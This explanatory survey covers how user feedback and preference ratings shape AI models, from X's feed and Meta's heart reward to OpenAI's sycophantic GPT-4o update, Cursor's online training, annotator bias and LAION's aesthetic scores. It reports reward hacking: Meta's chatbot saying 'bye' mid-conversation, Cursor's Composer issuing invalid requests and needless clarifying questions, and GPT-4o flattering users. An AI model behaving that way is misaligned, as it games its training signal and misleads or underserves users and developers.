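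Some reactions are better evidence than others of what people value. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in their feeds. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies barely did (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), probably because people often reply to argue. The accounts people followed also tended to share their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted tended slightly the other way (−0.15). This mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the promoted posts slightly matched Republicans' values.

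X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.027 = 0.127. A political insult with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29, so X shows it first, even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo. If the user then replies to the insult, the reply becomes a new training label in favour of showing more insults.

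Epstein and colleagues suggest this loop as a possible explanation but have not tested it. They also have little evidence on replies. They analysed 961 reactions from 149 people, and if replies made up 6.8% of these reactions, as in their overall figure, there were only about 65.

### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues chose to train on hearts because they were a better predictor than thumbs-up clicks of whether a new user would still be active in the second week. A heart rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Hearts may not cause people to stay, though, since someone who already likes the chatbot will probably both give more hearts and come back.

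The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict the probability that a reply would receive a heart. Only 100,000 of the replies had one. The other 900,000 counted as negative examples, although most of their readers had presumably never considered reacting. The predictions were still useful. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on users.

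To train a new chatbot, the team combined this reward model with two others, built from annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then ran an *A/B test*, randomly assigning users to different versions and comparing the results. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
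|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per million messages, roughly | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% gain is clear, but the smaller gain could be from about 1% to 19%. That range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent when one user may have sent several.

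The most visible change was a bubblier tone. When a user said thank you, the ordinary version wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while the version with a weight of 0.1 wished them a blessed day filled with joy, love and positivity. Replies had more exclamation marks but did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users already gave them most often.

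The chatbot also began to say goodbye for no reason. Users often tap a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to have a heart as the average message. The reward model learned that "bye" and hearts went together, but not that both occurred because the conversation was ending. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said "bye" turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score in a way that does not serve what the score was meant to measure.

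Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because only the gap between two scores matters. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the ordinary version's answer to the most heart-driven version's about 56% of the time.

Training for hearts conflicted more directly with safety. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one, so the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Trying to filter such cases out of the training data hardly helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to offset the problem. That worked only partly, since unsafe answers became slightly more common in both heart-trained versions. Han and colleagues suggest that future versions could aim for hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which might allow the chatbot to say goodbye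 at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

### Thumbs at OpenAI

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives the example of a user who asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists worse effects, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

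The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI combines many rewards in training, as Meta did, and its early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, so thumbs favour agreement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report more firmly that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account describes an attempt to retrain the model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much of the effect came from that reward and how much from other changes, such as fresher data and better memory of past conversations in ChatGPT.

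OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard tests covered skills such as maths and coding, as well as safety and personality, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who liked the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much people use the product. Counting thumbs-up will make a model look better if it has learned to win them by flattery.

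In the remaining check, experienced staff talked to the model. OpenAI writes that some of them found its behaviour slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, managers gave more weight to the numbers than to the staff's concerns.

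To address the gap in testing, OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy, planned trials with volunteers, and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would announce even small updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to change the training signal by giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help, depending on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If it counts return visits, the flattering version would have scored well, at least over the length of the test.

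The pressure to please users also outlasted the update. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was one of those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "too sycophant-y and annoying". GPT-5, released in August, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was live for only a few days, so its thumbs reward can't explain cases spread over months.

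### Five hours at Cursor

Programmers react to code in ways that are easier to interpret. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests the next change as the programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how to turn this into a reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

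0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so training teaches the model to make no suggestion when the chance is lower. The real reward is more complicated, but the idea is the same. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that programmers accepted was 28% higher relative to the old model's. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

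Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits whole projects and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current model, converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the training method needs reactions to the model it is adjusting, which may no longer behave as last month's model did.

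In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that users kept in their code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Cursor has since released newer models, including Composer 2.5 in May 2026.

Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. To read a file or run a command, it has to write a request in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid request, so that example earned neither reward nor penalty. On difficult tasks, training therefore made valid but unsuccessful attempts less likely without discouraging invalid requests. Composer began to produce invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures.

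In the other loophole, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the task. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This was harder to notice than the broken requests because a clarifying question is often the right response. But the reward never made asking another question worse than making an edit, so the share of responses with edits kept falling. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward.

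Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely with live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to get something done will complain. This is plausible for code, because a programmer whose program doesn't run has a reason to complain. It is less convincing for conversation, since the people who tried the flattering GPT-4o in OpenAI's A/B test liked it. Even at Cursor, users' complaints didn't stop either habit from forming, because the reward didn't include a penalty for annoying users with unnecessary questions.

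### What is a complaint worth?

A user who writes "label the y-axis" tells the developer much more than one who clicks a thumbs-down. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such remarks in two public collections of chatbot conversations: LMSYS, from a site where people compare models, and WildChat, from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their conversations. After labelling 109 conversations by hand, they found that more than half of users' messages later in a conversation contained feedback. Nearly all of it was negative, with users rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake or asking for something missing.

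Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the chatbot to do something harmful, and users praised it for complying. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward some of these harmful ones.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints make good training data. They asked a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to rewrite answers that users had complained about. For one set of rewrites they gave it only the original request, and for the other they added the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for testing, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. In each cell below, the first score is for rewrites made without the complaint and the second is for rewrites made with it.

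| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that a rewrite based on a complaint includes things the user didn't mention in the original request. A model trained on such rewrites learns to guess what users want but haven't said, which is unhelpful when they have already spelled it out.

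Some of the noise came from the method rather than the users. Liu and colleagues used software to find feedback in the larger collections. When they checked the software against their own labels for whole conversations, it had found only 36% of the feedback, and about 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints are valuable and that the usual way of evaluating them hides this. They asked a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a smaller one, Qwen3-8B, to improve faulty answers, with or without a complaint about each answer. In one set of tests, they planted the faults, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial condition from a command, and used software to write the complaints. In the other set, the answers and complaints came from real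 conversations. An AI judge then checked whether each new answer had dealt with the complaint.

| Faults and model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge prefers the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, larger model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted, smaller model | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Real, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers only cases where the model fixed the fault with the complaint and failed without it. An AI judge saw both answers, but not the complaint, and picked the better one or called a tie. For the larger model's repairs of real answers, it chose the fixed one only about a third of the time. One reason seems to be that repairs made without a complaint more often changed the style, which the judge tended to favor. Models were also worse at judging faults they could not fix unaided, so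 a developer who relies on an AI judge may discard the feedback that would help the model most.

The results for real conversations are less certain than the table suggests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the AI's verdicts on whether a fault was fixed with those of human annotators, using Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for real ones, and the real-world percentages in all three columns depend on the AI's verdicts. The check also asked whether an answer dealt with the complaint, which favors a model that has read the complaint. I therefore put more weight on the results for planted faults, where the complaint still clearly helped and the judge still missed many of the larger model's fixes.

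The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a complaint helps a model repair the original answer, but they did not train a model on the results. They also dropped about half of the real complaints because these reflected one person's wishes, such as those of a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. Liu and colleagues kept such cases and tested whether training on them improved answers to other people's questions. The vegan recipe suits that user, but a model should not learn to give it to everyone who asks about pasta. The judge's blind spot may explain why Liu's own comparison of the rewrites favoured those made without the complaint, but it is a weaker explanation for the drop on WildBench, where the models were answering new questions that nobody had complained about.

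Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested vaguer complaints about planted faults. Some complaints stated only that the answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys. With these, the larger model fixed 3 percentage points more faults than with no complaint, and the smaller model fixed 10 points more. When the complaint explained the fix, the gains were 9 points for the larger model and 32 for the smaller.

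### Who bothers to react?

Most users never click anything. Those who do tend to react when an answer delights them or, more often, when it fails, so their clicks are not a random sample. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 6,200 good and 3,800 bad. If 2% of the people with a good answer click thumbs-up and 10% of those with a bad one click thumbs-down, the company receives 124 thumbs-up and 380 thumbs-down. About 25% of the clicks are positive, although 62% of the answers were good.

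The company could correct for this if it knew how much more often displeased users react. It cannot work that out from the clicks alone, because chatbots of very different quality could receive the same 124 and 380 clicks.

| How many times more often displeased users react | Share of good answers implied by the same clicks |
|---|---|
| 1 (equally often) | 25% |
| 2.5 | 45% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 77% |

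In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated user clicks on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer. By those scores, 62% of the answers were good. When displeased users reacted up to ten times as often as pleased ones, the estimate from clicks was 26%. Sorting conversations by topic and adjusting for each topic's frequency raised the estimate only to 36%, because displeased users were over-represented within each topic too.

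Morandi and Viswanathan's best method assumed that displeased users typically react about two and a half times as often as satisfied ones, and gave an estimate of 55%, with a range from 38% to 72%. When both groups reacted equally often in the simulation, the same assumption made the estimate worse than the raw clicks. Morandi and Viswanathan say that a company can work out this ratio from its own feedback, but counting clicks gives only the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up, which also depends on how good the answers are. They also mention a real system whose clicks suggested 34% when its true quality was 83%, but their source is their own earlier filing.

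The direction of the bias in user feedback depends on which buttons users are given. Meta's heart button had no negative counterpart, so the company collected feedback mainly from pleased users, many of them in emotional conversations. Its reward model then applied what it had learned from those conversations to every kind of request.

A company can get a better estimate by asking a random sample of users about particular answers, much as Milli's team asked about particular tweets, although some people will ignore the question. It can also use behaviour it records for every user. Cursor, for example, doesn't have to wait for the programmer to click anything, because it can check whether an edit survives, but some code survives because nobody has read it.

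## Whose words and values do language models pick up from feedback?

A chatbot may overuse the word "delve" because the word is common in its pretraining text or because annotators preferred answers that contain it. Researchers can tell which is the cause when a developer publishes both a *base model*, which has only been pretrained, and a version that has also gone through fine-tuning and feedback. If both versions overuse "delve", the overuse comes from pretraining. If only the later version does, something after pretraining caused it.

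Differences between Meta's Llama Instruct models and their base models need not come from feedback. The Instruct models were trained on preference data, but they also had other training, including fine-tuning on sample instructions and safety training. The developers of OLMo, an open model, also publish copies of it from between training stages, which allows a finer comparison.

### Did "delve" come from Africa?

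Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. "Delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. It was one of 21 words, including "underscores" and "showcasing", that had spread for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than scientists did.

The linguist Kingsley Ugwuanyi argues that the evidence does not support a popular theory that ChatGPT picked up the word "delve" from annotators in Africa (Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*). Ugwuanyi quotes an April 2024 Guardian article in which the journalist Alex Hern wrote that "delve" is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. Hern argued that the annotators had passed the word on to ChatGPT, "ending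 up with an AI system that writes slightly like an African". But in a large collection of online news, "delve into" is most frequent in Asian countries such as Malaysia and India, not in Nigeria or Ghana.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, and Hern could still be right about Nigerian English. Hern compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and Nigeria could rank below Malaysia while still using the phrase far more than either. The evidence also comes from news rather than business English. Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English and found no variety in which their 21 words were especially common, but most of its national sections have only about a million words. Before ChatGPT, "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words in the news, so a section of that size would contain one or two examples, too few to compare countries.

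The theory also requires annotators to prefer answers with these words. Juzek and Ward tested this with 201 people in India, who chose between two ChatGPT versions of the same abstract, one with at least three of the words and one with none. Participants slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the result was inconclusive, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58% chose the other version, perhaps because they already knew the word as a sign of AI. The design was also flawed, because forcing a word like "surpasses" into an abstract that had nothing to do with surpassing made the abstract worse.

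### What 400 recruits preferred

Juzek and Ward's follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, began with a before-and-after comparison. They gave Llama 3.2 Base and Llama 3.2 Instruct the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had each write the rest, about two million words per model.

| Word | Uses per million words, Base | Uses per million words, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
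| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

A rate of 0.6 means the base model used the word about once in the whole test, so the exact ratios are unreliable. "Radar" is in the table only because several of the abstracts were about radar. Even so, Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and used 813 of them more than the scientists had in their own second halves. Llama therefore seems to have acquired most of its odd vocabulary after pretraining. Juzek and Ward consider feedback the most plausible cause because nobody has linked the other stages to overused words, but their comparison can't rule those stages out.

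Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire annotators in poorer countries. Each participant chose between pairs of abstracts that Llama Instruct had written from the same notes. In each pair, one abstract had many of the words that Instruct favours and the other had few. They excluded 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

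Juzek and Ward had removed every version of these abstracts that contained "delve" or any of 20 other notorious words, because readers had started to react against those words. The experiment therefore has no data on "delve", and it covers words like "underscore" only if they were not filtered out.

The 52.4% is also less certain than it looks. Based on a simple count, it is very unlikely to be chance, but that assumes the ratings are independent, and they came from 213 people judging 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for this, which gave the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 55.5%. They report this result as highly significant, but they tested 52.4% against zero when they should have tested it against 50%. In the pairs where the wordier abstract included "nuanced", the word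 with the biggest jump in Llama, only 46.6% chose that abstract.

If the preference is real, training could turn it into a strong habit even though it is small, as an earlier section explained. That would support the idea that feedback contributes to overused words. It would not show that African English is responsible, because nobody outside Africa and Southeast Asia rated the abstracts. People in Ohio might also have chosen the same versions 52.4% of the time, in which case the annotators' dialect would not explain the preference. The earlier experiment in India can't serve as the comparison group because it used different abstracts and a different way of adding the words.

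Juzek and Ward leave the cause of the preference open. Their participants were 30 years old on average, and almost all the overused words were already spreading before ChatGPT, so younger people everywhere might share it. Alternatively, people who skim an unfamiliar text may take scholarly words as a sign of quality. Showing the same pairs to people of the same age in Lagos and Ohio, with and without time pressure, would help separate these explanations.

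Working conditions might matter too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress changes which answers annotators prefer, and that a change shared by many annotators would not average out. They propose ways to test this but have no data yet. We can't learn much about it from Juzek and Ward's participants, who earned about $15 an hour for a short survey.

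Some preferences now come from AI models instead of people. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines four public preference datasets for the origin of another verbal habit, the stock contrast. AI judges chose the preferred responses in two of them, one of which has 270,000 pairs rated by GPT-4o. A model trained on such data could pick up a verbal habit from another model, whatever English the annotators speak.

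### Whose English does a chatbot write?

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found almost no Nigerian or Kenyan grammar in ChatGPT's answers. Some might have turned up if annotators' English had strongly shaped ChatGPT. The researchers sent GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the answers, such as leaving out "a" in Kenyan English.

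| Variety | Features in the replies, as a share of those in the messages |
|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% |
| Standard British | 72% |
| Indian | 16% |
| Nigerian | 13% |
| Kenyan | 10% |
| Irish, African American, Scottish, Singaporean, Jamaican | 2–4% each |

The American figure is high partly because GPT-3.5 writes American English anyway. It never introduced a feature of the eight less prestigious varieties on its own. Among those eight, it kept more features of those with more potential speakers, which suggests that the amount of pretraining text matters. The comparison is rough because the American and British messages came from Reddit and many of the others from private letters. The results make it hard to believe that ChatGPT writes like an African in any broad sense, but they don't refute the "delve" theory, since a word can spread without the grammar around it.

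One reason may be the annotators' instructions. Ugwuanyi cites a study in which annotators in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines, Nigeria and the United States felt constrained by strict quality rules based on Western norms. Under such rules, a company can hire Nigerians and still collect judgements about what counts as good American English.

Native speakers also rated replies to the other eight varieties worse than replies to standard English for stereotyping (by 19%), demeaning content (25%) and condescension (15%). When Fleisig and colleagues asked the models to imitate the sender's style, GPT-4's replies were warmer and showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but were 18% worse for stereotyping. Both models are long out of date, so these figures describe how chatbots responded to dialects a few years ago.

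The "delve" controversy has affected people whether or not the theory is true. In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham posted that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school, and that foreign students already face suspicion of cheating when they write well.

### Why familiar text wins

Annotators may also share preferences unrelated to where they live. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had scored correctness and helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had equal correctness scores. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model assigned to its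 words.

The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. Changing an answer from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical would raise its chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points, depending on the base model. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A base model may also assign higher probability to clear, well-organised writing, which annotators have good reason to prefer.

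In theory, this preference makes a model's output more uniform. If the reward for an answer includes α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, then among equally good answers, training produces

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β),

where β is the penalty setting from the section on preference data. Suppose a base model tells one coffee joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time. An exponent of 2 would raise the first joke's share to 69%. With β at 0.1 and the lower of the two estimates of α, 0.57, the exponent is 6.7 and the share is 94%.

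But the team estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For jokes of 20 tokens, correcting for this makes α twenty times smaller, which lowers the exponent to about 1.3 and the first joke's share to 63%. The bias should still push a model towards its most typical answers, but the effect may be much weaker than the formula first suggests.

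Typicality bias also can't explain why models use "nuanced" or "underscore" so often. The base version of Llama hardly used these words, so a preference for typical text should have made them rarer. Uniform answers and odd vocabulary probably have different causes, even if feedback contributes to both.

There is good evidence that different language models write similar stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, collected stories people had written for 44 Reddit prompts and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. Annotators in India and Nigeria saw a reference story and picked which of two others had the more similar plot. When the reference came from a model, they chose another model's story over a person's 91% of the time.

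Software extended the comparison to all ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. When the reference and one candidate both came from the same large model, the software usually picked that candidate 80% to 90% of the time. When the reference and one candidate both came from people, it picked the human candidate only 31% of the time. A person's story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's.

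Comparing copies of OLMo suggests that preference training reduces variety. The copy that had gone through fine-tuning but not preference training had the least self-similar stories of the ten models, at 63%. Adding randomness to its word choices made its stories more varied, but did little for the copies trained on preferences. Preference training can't be the whole cause, though, because even the fine-tuned copy without it wrote stories that rarely resembled a person's. The base model might have shown how much pretraining contributes, but it couldn't write a coherent story. Uniformity isn't inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned models can also be too varied, depending on the model and the data.

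Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. This approach made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. According to *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking for all the answers at once works about as well without the probabilities. The model can therefore still produce the other jokes after feedback training. Variety in whole plots may be harder to recover. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models the earlier stories and asked for something as different as possible, but this had little effect.

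### Do models share the public's values?

The people who judge answers can influence a model's values as well as its style. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT mostly spoke English, and OpenAI acknowledged that they did not represent everyone who would use its models. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) sought feedback from a broader group. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Participants described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot, then talked to models about controversial and value-laden subjects and rated the answers. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what a good answer was, and linked each rating to the participant's profile.

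A later survey, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), compared models with whole populations. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced and one was Llama's ordinary answer. Most requests concerned one of two scales from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression.

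The team then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o place their answers on the scales. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. In all five countries, people's scores centred on the balanced answers and spread out in every direction. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both scales.

Some of the spread among people is probably noise. If the requests were evenly divided, each person's score on a scale rests on about seven choices, so even someone who chose at random could score far from the middle. A model's score averages about three times as many answers. The more important finding is that all 21 models lean the same way, which noise can't explain.

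These findings suggest that models reflect part of the Western public, probably a more educated part. "Western" alone is too broad, because many Americans, French and Italians also preferred traditional or security-minded answers. The 41% figure compares models with everybody at once, so it can't show which group they resemble most. The evidence on education comes from earlier research, cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, in which language datasets and models agreed most with Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

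The survey can't show whether this lean comes from pretraining or feedback, because it covered only finished models. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. Since nearly all existing preference data is in English, the difference between languages may well come from the pretraining text.

### Would more varied annotators change the model?

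Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One annotator would prefer an answer that mentions the comfort of faith, and another a secular one. If both candidate answers say only that healing takes time, the religious annotator has no way to record her preference.

Annotators often can't choose the kind of answer they prefer because it isn't among the options. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew four answers from the same model, the set included a traditional one only about 15% of the time. In the remaining sets, an annotator who always wanted a traditional answer would have to choose on some other basis, such as length or tone.

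The team tested whether this limits what a model can learn. For requests from PRISM, they had GPT-4o play an annotator who always picks the answer closer to a particular value, such as tradition, and then trained Llama models on its choices. When GPT-4o chose among PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the chosen value hardly more than before training. The result was similar when all the answers came from one Llama model.

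For a third version, the researchers asked Llama to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. A model fine-tuned on choices among these answers beat the original at expressing the chosen value in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. So a perfectly consistent annotator could teach a model a lot by choosing among varied answers, but very little by choosing among similar ones. The same GPT-4o judge made the choices and scored the results, so the experiment shows what a model could learn from a dataset, and real annotators would be less consistent.

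The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset from the same five countries. The table compares it with PRISM and with HH, an earlier dataset from Anthropic.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
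| Annotators per request | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 requests |

At least ten people judged each of those 2,582 requests, so researchers can see whether annotators disagree about the same answers. In 44% of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice.

A more varied group of annotators is therefore useful only if the answers they see differ in ways they care about. Even then, a developer could lose the variety in their choices by training a single reward model on all of them.

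## Whose taste do image generators learn?

A developer of an image generator can also end up with a single score that stands for many people's taste. The developer can use people's ratings at two points. Before training, it can score pictures from the web for beauty and discard those with low scores. Later, it can show people pictures the model has made, record which ones they choose, and adjust the model to make more like those. In both cases, software applies the taste of a fairly small group to pictures the group never saw.

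### How LAION scored two billion pictures

LAION is a German non-profit that collected links to 5.86 billion captioned pictures from the web. Its founder, a high school teacher named Christoph Schuhmann, wanted a subset that looked good. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes software that predicts how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?"

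The software starts with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Here the *x*s are CLIP's numbers, and training adjusts *b* and the *w*s to bring the score close to the ratings people gave. The score doesn't depend on the caption. The ratings came from three collections. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced these collections through code, posts and an unlisted video.

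| Collection | Pictures | Who rated them | Median ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA: photographs from the contest site dpchallenge.com | 255,530 | Members of the site, 2002–2012 | 201 |
| SAC: AI-generated pictures | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts, through a Discord bot | 1 |
| LAION-Logos: logos from the web | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

The AI enthusiasts who rated images for SAC had agreed to this use of their ratings, but the photographers had not. Researchers had copied the photographers' votes from the contest site a decade earlier.

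Schuhmann put each collection into the training data once. The 200 or so votes on a photograph were averaged into one number, so one person's rating of a generated picture could count for as much as all of them. Fifty people supplied 87% of SAC's ratings, and SAC made up about a third of the pictures, so those fifty supplied roughly 30% of the training examples. More complicated models predicted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann chose a simple one because he preferred the look of the pictures it ranked highest.

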